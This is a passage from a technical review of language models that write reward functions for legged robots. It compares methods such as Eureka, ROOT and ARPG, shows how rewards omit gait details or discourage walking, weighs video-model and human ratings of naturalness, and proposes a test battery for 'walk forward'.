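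Every term in the reward corresponds to a phrase in the prompt. The prompt doesn't mention feet, and the reward has no term for their air time, clearance, slipping or order of contact. Ma and colleagues report that the instructions about a steady torso and smooth movement led to natural gaits. If so, the gait improved as a side effect, much as it did under the energy penalties described earlier.

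The researchers tested the effect of the added sentences on a real Go1. They trained one policy with a reward from the original Eureka method, which has no safety instruction, and another with the reward in the table. Neither policy trained with domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties in simulation. On a 5-metre track, the Eureka policy failed to walk, while the other averaged 1.21 m/s. Adding randomisation chosen by GPT-4 raised the average to 1.66 m/s. A policy trained with a reward and randomisation settings designed by people averaged 1.32 m/s. The comparison appears to use one final reward from each prompt, so chance may account for part of the difference.

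The high target speed prevents the multiplied terms from making standing still attractive. A motionless robot with perfect posture earns exp(−2), or 0.14. A robot running at the target speed of 2 m/s earns about 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.90, or 0.53, if its torso is 2 cm too low and tilts by 5 degrees, and its output changes by 1 unit per step. If the target were 0.5 m/s, the motionless robot would earn 0.61, more than a robot moving at that speed with the same faults.

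A prompt may also have to include numerical information. For another task, in which the Go1 balanced on a yoga ball, the researchers told GPT-4 that torque readings would be large and that any torque term should have a weight near 0.00001. GPT-4 could not have worked out the scale of the torques from the code, because they came from a separate model whose workings the code didn't show.

### From "run forward" to a description of the legs

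A prompt can describe the legs as well as the torso. For example, a user could replace "run forward" with "trot forward at 1 m/s" and add the phrases in the table. Each phrase suggests a reward term from the earlier sections.

| Added phrase | Reward term it suggests | Movement that scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal legs move together, in alternation | Contact schedule with the pairs half a cycle apart | Pronk, pace and bound |
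| Two strides a second | Speed of the schedule's clock | Quick shuffle |
| Trunk 0.30 m above the ground | Penalty on (h − 0.30)² | Crouch |
| Lift each foot 6 cm | Penalty on the difference from that swing height | Low shuffle |
| Don't drag any feet | Penalty on the speed of feet touching the ground | Dragged leg |
| Keep at least two feet on the ground | Penalty when fewer than two feet are in contact | Hop with a flight phase |

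Small changes in wording matter. Without "in alternation", the first phrase would also describe a pronk, because in a pronk all four legs move together, including the diagonal pairs. "Two-beat gait" specifies two landings per stride but not how many strides the robot takes each second. "Don't shuffle" identifies a fault without specifying how high the robot should lift its feet, so the model has to choose a height. Even when the phrase is precise, the model can still write the wrong formula or weight.

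SayTap (2023) does not need a new reward for each description. Its language model translates an instruction into a foot-contact pattern, a grid of zeros and ones that shows when each foot should touch the ground. A policy already trained to follow such patterns then executes this one. The instruction therefore controls the rhythm directly, while details such as foot clearance depend on how engineers trained the policy. Language models can also write the temporal-logic rules described earlier.

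### ROOT: expanding the task and watching the result

*ROOT* starts from the problem of a reward that omits part of the intended gait. In its hypothetical opening example, a quadruped told to trot forward might pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, earning a high reward for forward motion without trotting.

The paper defines the "behavioral gap" for a reward r and a task description T as

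Δ(r; T) = E[d(τ, T)]

Here τ is a movement produced by a policy trained with r, and d is the difference a person would see between that movement and the one they intended. E is the average over many such movements. A computer can't calculate d directly, so ROOT looks for differences using a model that can interpret video.

ROOT first expands the description into a longer specification, which lists the physical signals that matter for the task and the ways a robot is likely to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then writes several rewards, and ROOT trains a policy with each. Gemini 3.1 Pro describes, from videos, what the trained robot got right and wrong.

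ROOT records every attempt in a tree, including the reward code, the training statistics, the video comments and the lessons drawn from them. Before the next attempt, one language-model role proposes a change, another criticises it, and a third decides which earlier reward to revise and how. Eureka always builds on the best reward from its previous round, but ROOT can return to an older one if later changes made the movement worse.

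People still supplied some of the knowledge about gaits. The detailed trot description specifies both diagonal pairs of legs and states that the pairs alternate. For trotting and pacing, ROOT's prompt also requires reward terms for orientation, body height, air time, contact timing and the sideways spacing of the feet. The language model writes and adjusts these terms, but it doesn't have to work out that they are needed.

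The paper compares ROOT with Eureka, Text2Reward, Language to Rewards, CARD and LAPP on seven simulated tasks. CARD revises reward code using feedback from training, and LAPP learns from a language model's preferences. The simulated bodies include the four-legged Ant, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. The first five rows give accuracy as a percentage, and the last two give average speed multiplied by the fraction of the trial survived.

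| Task | Eureka | Text2Reward | Language to Rewards | CARD | LAPP | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, trot | 79.6 | 78.1 | 9.8 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Go2, pace | 74.9 | 77.5 | 13.7 | 76.1 | 7.5 | 78.4 |
| Go2, canter | 0.8 | 67.8 | 1.4 | 19.1 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Ant, sideways crab-crawl | 1.8 | 65.2 | 32.3 | 1.4 | 31.2 | 47.7 |
| Ant, spider-like creep | 1.0 | 15.9 | 35.0 | 12.6 | 54.4 | 35.5 |
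| Hopper, fast hopping | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1.71 | 0.10 | 1.82 |
| HalfCheetah, fast running | 1.79 | 7.08 | 6.50 | 6.75 | 3.42 | 6.99 |

For the trot and pace, accuracy is the product of scores for survival, velocity tracking, foot coordination and smoothness. This measure is strict, since a robot scoring 0.95 on all four would reach only 81%. For the canter, accuracy is the share of gait cycles with footfalls in the right order, adjusted for survival.

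ROOT ranked first or second on every task, but its lead was often small. It beat Text2Reward by less than one percentage point on the pace and trailed Text2Reward on the crab-crawl. People who compared videos of the canter and the two Ant gaits preferred ROOT's movement in 51% to 63% of cases, excluding ties. LAPP normally adds its preferences to an engineered reward, which the researchers removed here, so its scores may understate what the full method can do.

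Eureka, Text2Reward and CARD all reached at least 74% on both the trot and the pace. All the methods received the same descriptions, which named the pairs of legs that should move together. This detailed wording may have helped several methods, but the researchers didn't repeat the tasks with shorter descriptions.

On a real Go2, the trot learned in simulation kept its alternating diagonal pattern without further training. Over seven or eight trials per controller, it had a steadier rhythm than both Unitree's own controller and a policy trained on a hand-engineered reward.

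### What history and video added

To test the parts of the system, the researchers repeated the search on three tasks, first without the record of earlier attempts and then without the video feedback as well.

| Version | Crab-crawl | Spider-like creep | Canter | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and video | 47.7% | 35.5% | 70.5% | 51.2% |
| Video only | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.6% | 10.7% |
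| Neither | 1.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Both the video and the record of earlier attempts seem to help, and the record has the larger effect. The experiment doesn't include a version with the record but no video, so it can't show how much video adds to the complete system.

The reported variation also comes from repeated trials of each selected policy, not from repeated searches, but the results of automated reward design vary a lot between searches. Text2Reward was more accurate than ROOT without its history on all three tasks, even though this version of ROOT still had video feedback. The search for that version may have been unlucky, or the rest of ROOT's procedure may work poorly without the history.

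All three versions used the same task definitions. The ablation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a longer description.

### Does a longer description help?

Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, come closer to testing this. In their system, ARPG, a sequence of language-model agents defines a robot's objective, measurements, actions, constraints and reward, with checks along the way. The researchers gave ARPG and four other systems a detailed description of humanoid walking, then one without explicit guidance on how to set up the problem. The table shows how many of ten attempts produced a valid learning problem.

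| System | Detailed description | Underspecified description |
|---|---|---|
| ARPG | 9 | 8 |
| Codex | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 |

The shorter description helped Codex considerably and made little difference to the others. Je-Gal and colleagues suggest that the shorter version let Codex rely on general knowledge of locomotion, while the extra details made it harder to produce a consistent set-up. With ten attempts, one success gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 40% and seven give 40% to 89%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. ARPG also used a different language model in the two tests, which makes its scores harder to compare.

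The study measures whether the learning problem is well formed, not whether the robot walks as intended. Even the researchers' separate test of trained humanoids checks only survival, height, uprightness, heading and an average speed of at least 0.5 m/s, so a humanoid that hopped steadily forward could pass.

The closest test for gait is the comparison described earlier, in which Atasever and colleagues gave Text2Reward one prompt that named gaits and one that did not. Naming the gaits corrected the movement only at the lowest speeds, and it increased energy use. The cost of transport rose from 0.91 to 1.10 at 0.3 m/s and from 0.74 to 1.04 at 1.0 m/s.

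Text2Reward's code used only measurements from the current moment, which may help explain the mixed result. It could reward having a diagonal pair of feet on the ground, but it had no direct record of whether the pairs had been alternating. A more detailed prompt can't fully solve this if the reward code doesn't have the necessary measurements.

Experiments outside locomotion suggest that the best level of detail in a description depends on the task. *Text2Touch* (2025), which uses language models to write rewards for a robot hand, found that simple descriptions were unclear and overly detailed ones introduced unwanted human biases. *Robometer* (2026) uses a model to score a robot's progress through a task. In a single illustrative example, the model's estimate stalled or sometimes fell as the robot worked when the instruction to make coffee was brief, but rose steadily when the instructions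 were detailed. For a walking robot, a detailed prompt might specify a foot height that suits a flat floor but not stairs.

### Rewards that discourage walking

A language model can also add too many restrictions. Je-Gal and colleagues inspected rewards from systems they were comparing with ARPG and found several that made forward motion pay only when the robot was already well balanced. One humanoid reward from Claude Code was, in part,

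r = 3.5 tanh(v) × u × d + u + 0.8d + 0.5k

Here v is forward speed, counted as zero if the robot moves backwards. The function tanh(v) rises with speed and levels off at 1. The scores u, d and k measure uprightness, heading and height. The full reward also subtracts penalties for vertical motion, hopping, low height and early failure.

Suppose the three posture scores range from 0 to 1. An upright robot that stands still earns the full 2.3 for posture. If it takes a few clumsy steps at 0.3 m/s, its uprightness and heading scores might fall to 0.5. The table compares the results before penalties.

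| Movement | Posture reward | Forward reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing upright | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Clumsy steps | 1.40 | 0.25 | 1.65 |
| Clumsy steps, with forward reward added separately | 1.40 | 1.02 | 2.42 |
| Good walk at 1 m/s | 2.30 | 2.67 | 4.97 |

A good walk earns far more than standing still, so the reward ranks the finished behaviours correctly. But walking is hard to learn because the first clumsy steps lower the total reward. If forward speed were rewarded separately, those steps would score slightly higher than standing, before subtracting penalties.

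Claude Code's programs ran without errors in nine of ten attempts on both the humanoid and Ant tasks, but none produced a successful walking policy. With ARPG, four humanoid attempts and nine Ant attempts succeeded. Je-Gal and colleagues say that the multiplied terms "may weaken" the signal needed to discover walking. They didn't retrain without the multiplication, and some of the generated rewards had other faults.

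DrEureka's reward also multiplies speed by posture, yet it produced a robot that ran. It gave no separate reward for posture, so a motionless robot received only 14% of the maximum. In the humanoid example, standing still earns 46% as much as a good walk. The separate posture rewards may therefore matter as much as the multiplication, although a humanoid is also harder to balance than a Go1.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in a reward that a language model wrote for a simulated walker. The model correctly included forward speed, uprightness and torso height, but it added them in a way that favoured standing still early in training, when the walker was barely moving and only the two posture terms gave it useful guidance. The reward also penalised walking faster than 1 m/s and standing taller than 1.2 m, although the original task allowed both.

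A reward can follow the description exactly and still be hard to learn from. In *Hyperagents* (2026), AI agents write rewards for a simulated Go2, and one task is to maximise the height of its torso. Rewarding torso height directly always produced a robot that stood as tall as possible and never learned to jump, even though jumping would have scored higher.

Other failures came from the ambiguity of "forward". Some of the Ant set-ups that Je-Gal and colleagues inspected measured velocity relative to the robot's body but defined the reward by a fixed direction in the world. If the robot turns 60 degrees and moves at 1 m/s in the direction it faces, it advances at only 0.5 m/s in the original direction. DrEureka's prompt avoided this ambiguity by specifying the global x-axis, and the generated code used the matching velocity.

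### Comparing behaviours instead of describing them

Because a bad gait is often easier to recognise than to describe, people can also help by commenting on movements or choosing between them.

In one Eureka experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and wrote comments after each round, which GPT-4 used in place of the automatic summary to revise the reward. Twenty people who had not worked on the project then compared the resulting gait with the best one from the fully automatic process. A large majority preferred the gait developed with human comments, although it was slightly slower and so had a lower task score.

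In Language-Guided Preference Learning, a language model first proposes several ways for a quadruped to carry out an instruction, and a person then refines the movement by choosing among them instead of commenting on them. Starting from these proposals rather than random gaits reduces the number of comparisons needed. LAPP replaces the person with a language model, which compares numerical records of the robot's states and actions. This removes the human labour, but the result depends on whether the model can recognise a good gait from those records.

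A preference alone doesn't show what should change. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use video to produce more specific criticism in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. Their system divides an instruction into subtasks. For a humanoid delivering a package, these include walking to the package, standing behind it, making contact and pushing it to the target.

The system trains policies with several candidate rewards and records videos of each. A model then scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The system selects the reward with the highest average score and revises it using a summary of the failures. In the package task, Eureka's humanoid reached the goal by throwing the package, while the new system's humanoid pushed it as instructed. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same language model, instructions and computing budget.

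The two methods achieved similar success rates on four humanoid tasks, but GPT-4.1, which rated videos of the policies, scored the video-guided ones higher for following the instructions. Such ratings can be wrong. The researchers tested only manipulation tasks, so they didn't show that the method can correct a shuffle or a dragged leg, though it could in principle treat "lift each foot clear of the ground" as a subtask. Between rounds, the system also rewrites ambiguous or incomplete subtasks, so the description can become more specific as the reward improves.

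## Judging whether the gait is the intended one

A test can omit the same things the reward omits. The bound-like gait described earlier, for example, passed every speed test. The table lists eight common measures, what each one detects and which faults it can miss.

| Measure | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | Standing still, moving too slowly | Hopping, shuffling, dragging |
| Survival | Falls | Any stable gait, and standing still |
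| Cost of transport | Wasteful movement | Unwanted gaits that happen to be cheap |
| Contact pattern | Feet landing in the wrong order | Low swings, bad posture, hard landings |
| Phase consistency | Legs drifting in and out of step | Any steady gait, right or wrong |
| Joint jerk | Abrupt movement, rapid tapping | Legs that barely move |
| Human ratings | Odd movement that nobody thought to measure | Forces, torques, small slips |
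| Ratings by video models | Falls, large differences in quality | Footfall order, faults in a single limb |

### Rhythm, smoothness and contact

*ROOT* reports two measures of rhythm from the trials on a real Go2 described earlier. Phase offset is the average timing difference between the two legs of a diagonal pair, in degrees of the step cycle, and is 0 in an ideal trot. Phase consistency measures how steadily the pair keeps its timing, on a scale from 0 to 1. ROOT's controller had the highest consistency, but Unitree's own controller had an average offset closer to 0. A pair of legs can therefore do well on one measure and less well on the other.

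These two numbers are not enough to identify a trot. In a pronk, the legs within each diagonal pair also have an offset of 0 and can have perfect consistency. A steady pace can have perfect consistency too, but its offset is 180 degrees. To confirm a trot, an engineer also has to check that the two diagonal pairs are half a cycle apart.

Joint jerk is the rate at which a joint's acceleration changes. If a joint swings back and forth as a sine wave with amplitude A and frequency f, its root-mean-square jerk is

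J = A(2πf)³ / √2

A joint that swings 0.3 radians either way twice a second has a jerk of about 420 rad/s³. A quick shuffle of 0.05 radians four times a second has a jerk of about 560, because jerk grows with the cube of frequency. But if the shuffle slows to twice a second, its jerk falls to 70, and a leg that is held still and dragged has a jerk of 0. Low jerk is therefore a good sign only if the legs are also taking proper steps.

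Contact patterns come closest to the definition of a gait, but they depend on knowing when a foot is down. *RoboMoCap* (2026), which presents a collection of recorded human movement, inferred contact from the height and speed of the feet and checked the results against markers on the soles. Even with its reference recordings of the body, the F1 score, which balances missed contacts against false ones, was only 93.6%.

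A height threshold can also miss real steps. For the canter and the Ant gaits, ROOT's test normally counts a foot as down when it is less than 5 cm above the ground. In the energy-saving trot that Kordos and colleagues trained, the robot lifted its feet only 2.3 cm on flat ground. If the test measured height at the sole, it would record that robot as never lifting a foot.

### High scores for unnatural walking

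*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, tests whether high-scoring policies move as people expect. The policies came from several methods in which language models write rewards. Two of the authors rated 257 video clips covering 22 simulated tasks, most of which involved robot arms. Sixty-seven clips came from HumanoidBench, a benchmark in which a humanoid had to walk or crawl.

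The raters scored completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected) on five-point scales, and stated their confidence. They saw the clips in random order, without the name of the method.

On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were zero, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the one supplied with the benchmark, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. At least six of the nine received only zeros, since only three ratings were above zero.

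The reference reward for walking multiplies scores for upright posture, forward velocity close to 1 m/s and low control effort. None of these scores measures the order or timing of footsteps. To find out whether the reward or the training was at fault, the researchers hand-scripted two humanoid movements, one hopping while facing backwards and the other rocking in place. Both earned about as much reward as the best learned policies.

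The scripts reverse Ng's test, which scores an example of the intended behaviour, by scoring a deliberately wrong movement. If that movement earns a high score, the reward is faulty, and an engineer can discover this before training. Simple measurements would also have detected both wrong movements. Rocking in place covers no distance, and a trunk sensor shows that the hopping robot faces the wrong way.

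Two people who know the tasks and the study's purpose are a weak sample of human opinion. The researchers acknowledge this but expect most people to agree that the humanoids moved unnaturally. The scripted movements support their criticism of the reward without needing many raters.

The study's figures on agreement are less certain. The correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, but they both rated only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. Rough 95% confidence intervals are 0.64 to 0.92 for completion and 0.08 to 0.81 for naturalness, which overlap. The raters also gave identical scores more often for naturalness (53%) than for completion (42%). When they saw a clip again without warning, they repeated their own score 84% of the time for completion and 62% for naturalness.

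Agreement on naturalness probably depends on how bad the movement is. The raters were highly confident about every humanoid clip, but only about 60% of the clips from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. People may agree that a flailing humanoid isn't walking but still disagree about which of two decent walks looks better.

### Video models and contact data

ROOT's final evaluation uses three video models that were not used in the search. Each received video of the robot from the left, the right and above, along with the task description and facts from the simulator about falls. They rated posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5. The table lists their average ratings beside the measured accuracy described earlier.

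| Gait | Source of the reward | Video rating | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Trot | Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Trot | LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |
| Pace | Text2Reward | 4.39 | 77.5% |
| Pace | Language to Rewards | 4.39 | 13.7% |
| Pace | LAPP | 4.17 | 7.5% |

LAPP's trot received a rating of 3.94 out of 5 but had a measured accuracy of 0%. Two pacing policies received the same rating, although one was more than five times as accurate as the other. *ROOT* concludes that such ratings alone can't establish correct coordination.

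The comparison is somewhat unfair to the video models because they weren't instructed to rate speed, which affects accuracy. Accuracy is a product of several scores, including velocity tracking, so a robot that coordinates its legs well but moves at the wrong speed could score close to zero, and the product alone doesn't show which part failed. Even so, an engineer who relied on the models' ratings would have accepted policies that failed the test badly.

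On the crab-crawl and the spider-like creep, ROOT had lower contact accuracy than the best competing method, yet people who compared videos preferred ROOT's movement overall. The paper takes this as a sign that contact agreement doesn't fully capture what people asked for. That is plausible, because the descriptions also specified a low body, which contact data can't show.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the preference figures combine comparisons with all five other methods. ROOT's contact accuracy was well above the other methods' average on both tasks (48% against about 26% on the crab-crawl, and 36% against about 24% on the creep). People could have preferred ROOT overall without preferring it to the most accurate method.

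Other studies suggest that video models are better at broad comparisons than at detail. In *NextMotionQA* (2026), a study of human motion, Gemini 3.1 Flash's judgments matched people's reasonably well for single actions but poorly for the movement of particular body parts. At the body-part level, its ranking of whole systems correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.15). *RoboWorM* (2026) reports similar trouble with geometry and movement in generated videos of robots.

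*Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and human raters ranked three methods of generating videos of four-legged robots in the same order, including for naturalness. With only three methods, two rankings on any one quality would match by chance one time in six, and the methods may have differed enough to make them easy to rank.

How often a model samples the video also affects how well it can judge the gait. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the model that guided some of the searches saw 20 frames from each episode, or one every 50 steps on the humanoid tasks. If the controller runs at 50 steps a second, those frames are one second apart, and a robot taking two strides a second appears at the same point in its stride in every frame. Across all the study's tasks, ratings by Claude Opus 5 were furthest from the benchmark score on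 the best policies, by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings were off by about 0.23. A search that relies on such a model therefore gets less accurate ratings as the gait becomes good.

### A foot that never left the ground

Numerical measurements can also indicate success when the robot has not learned the skill. Bora trained the simulated humanoid described earlier to stand on one leg and lift the other. Training began with a small version of the movement and enlarged it in stages. A rule, called a gate, allowed each increase if the average joint error was below 0.25 radians.

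The robot passed every check with its foot still on the ground. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians, but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07. If one of n joints misses by e during a fraction ρ of the movement, and no other error exceeds ε, then the average error ē satisfies

ē ≤ ρe/n + ε

With ten joints and ρ = 0.3, the hip's error adds only 0.03 radians to the average. If the other errors were as large as 0.05, the gate would still accept an error of 6.7 radians, more than a full turn. A rule against falling didn't help, because a robot with both feet on the ground is hard to topple.

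Bora's repair uses the largest error among the joints that are supposed to move. It also requires the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the swing and to reach a minimum height. The gate's record was another warning sign, since it had allowed seven increases in a row, each about as soon as the rules permitted. It had never refused one, so its approvals gave no information about skill.

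A better gate would have detected this failure but not fixed it. The robot could not have balanced in the lifted pose, because its centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot. Bora corrected the pose by leaning the supporting leg, and recommends playing the reference motion on its own first to check that it can pass the gate.

The other fault came from the random variation that training adds to a policy's actions so that it explores. During training, the logged foot height was 61% to 69% of the target. When Bora ran the same policy without the random variation, the foot didn't rise at all. The variation was about 40 degrees at the ankles, enough to tip the foot onto its toe and raise the foot's centre of mass while it was carrying about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight.

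Collecting more data would not have corrected this, because the average settles on the height that the random movement produces. The fix is to test the policy without added random movement and to count foot height only while the foot carries less than 1 newton. Both faults occurred in simulation with one training seed, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Averages can hide bad walking in the same way. If three feet of a quadruped rise 8 cm and the fourth drags, the average clearance is still an acceptable 6 cm.

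### Whether "natural" is the right target

One argument for natural movement, made in *Humanoid Factors* (2026), is that an observer should be able to anticipate a humanoid's goal and timing from its movement alone. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds that a mechanical gait can look intimidating, make annoying noise and wear out parts of the feet.

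Naturalness also covers requirements that nobody wrote down. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that, as automated reward design improves, the gap between score and naturalness will widen unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness.

Human gait may be the wrong standard for a robot with a different body. Feng and colleagues compared a Unitree G1 running the company's own controller with 22 people at 28 speeds from 0.5 to 1.85 m/s. The robot's walk looked human, and its hip and knee angles closely followed the human pattern at most speeds. But its knees did much more of the work of moving the body forward than human knees do, and its ankles did much less. Human ankles store and return energy through tendons, while the G1 has stiff motors and no toe joint. Feng and colleagues suggest that relying on the knees may work for such a body, although they recommend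 springier feet and rewards for ankle push-off.

A robot's most human-looking gait may not be its best one. Van Marum and colleagues warn that closely imitating recorded movement can make it harder for a robot to recover from a push. Raters also have no familiar gait to compare with that of a six-legged or slab-shaped robot.

Human-likeness is also an unreliable standard. *Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converted 1,000 clips of people and humanoids into plain body models, so that raters saw the movement but not the surface of the body. Thirty people scored the clips from 0 to 5, and the study excluded five raters whose scores were inconsistent with the rest. Real humanoids averaged 2.61 for walking, but human walking averaged only 3.92. When people deliberately imitated robots, their scores partly overlapped with the robots'.

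The dispute is partly about what "natural" means. It can mean that a gait resembles a person's, or that it matches what the person giving the instruction expected. The raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* judged whether the gait matched expectations, which is close to judging intent. A humanoid that pushes off with its knees may fail a strict comparison with human walking and still walk as the person instructing it expected.

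Engineers can also directly measure several of the qualities that make a natural gait desirable. They can measure impact force and noise without comparing the robot to a human, and they can test whether its movement is predictable by asking observers to guess where it will stop. Ratings of naturalness are then most useful for finding faults that nobody has listed.

Using those ratings as a reward is riskier. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict them and propose using its predictions as a reward. The predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The network would still rate many movements differently from people, and a policy trained on its scores would tend to learn movements that the network scores too highly.

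### A minimal test battery for "walk forward"

The tests below combine measures from several of these studies. The engineer runs them on the finished policy without exploration noise. The limits suit a quadruped about the size of a Go2 on flat ground.

| Test | Pass condition | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Walk for ten seconds at slow, medium and fast commands | Distance within 15% of the command, trunk facing forwards | Standing, rocking in place, walking backwards or diagonally |
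| Stand on a zero command | Drift below 0.05 m/s | Creeping |
| Record the force on each foot | Each foot carries load and then drops below 1 newton in every stride, in the intended order | Hopping, dragging, holding a leg up |
| Measure the swing height of the lowest foot | At least 3 cm | Shuffling |
| Measure the sliding speed of the worst planted foot | At most 0.1 m/s on average | Skating, dragging |
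| Compare energy per metre, and work by the left and right legs, with a known good gait | Similar values | Waste, reliance on one side |
| Push the robot at random moments from four directions | Acceptable fall rate in the worst direction | Fragile gaits |
| Show clips to several people outside the project | No fault that several of them report | Anything missing from the rows above |

The limits for distance, swing height and sliding come from work described earlier and are starting points. Kordos and colleagues' 2.3 cm trot would fail the height test, although it may be adequate for a smooth floor. The person also has to specify the order in which the feet move, because "walk forward" leaves open whether a trot is acceptable.

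The distance test needs no special equipment. Van Marum and colleagues command a constant speed for a set time and measure how far the robot goes, so a robot told to walk at 1 m/s for ten seconds should cover 10 metres. Slow commands matter because some faults are worst at low speed. On Feng and colleagues' index, the left-right difference in the G1's joint work was about eleven times the human figure at 0.5 m/s, but less than twice the human figure at 1.5 m/s. At the slower speed, its joint angles were hardly less symmetrical than a person's, so a video would probably not have revealed the problem. The test battery therefore measures work as well as movement.

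The pushes have to come at random moments because a robot's balance changes during each step. When Bora reset all the simulated robots together and then pushed them at the same moment, a gentle push of 0.5 m/s from one side toppled 88% of them, while a push of 2 m/s from the same side toppled only 50%. With random timing, the fall rate while walking rose steadily from 3% for the gentlest push to 47% for the strongest. Reporting the worst direction also matters. One of Bora's summaries showed no falls because it included only the best direction, while 38% of the robots fell in another. On a real robot, van Marum and colleagues apply repeatable pushes with a hanging weight on a rope that detaches after a set time.

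The clips shown to raters should include a known good gait and a deliberately bad one, such as a scripted hop. If raters can't tell those two apart, the fact that they report no faults in the new gait is weak evidence that it is good. If several raters report the same fault, such as a stiff hind leg, the engineer can measure it and add that measurement to the battery before training again.
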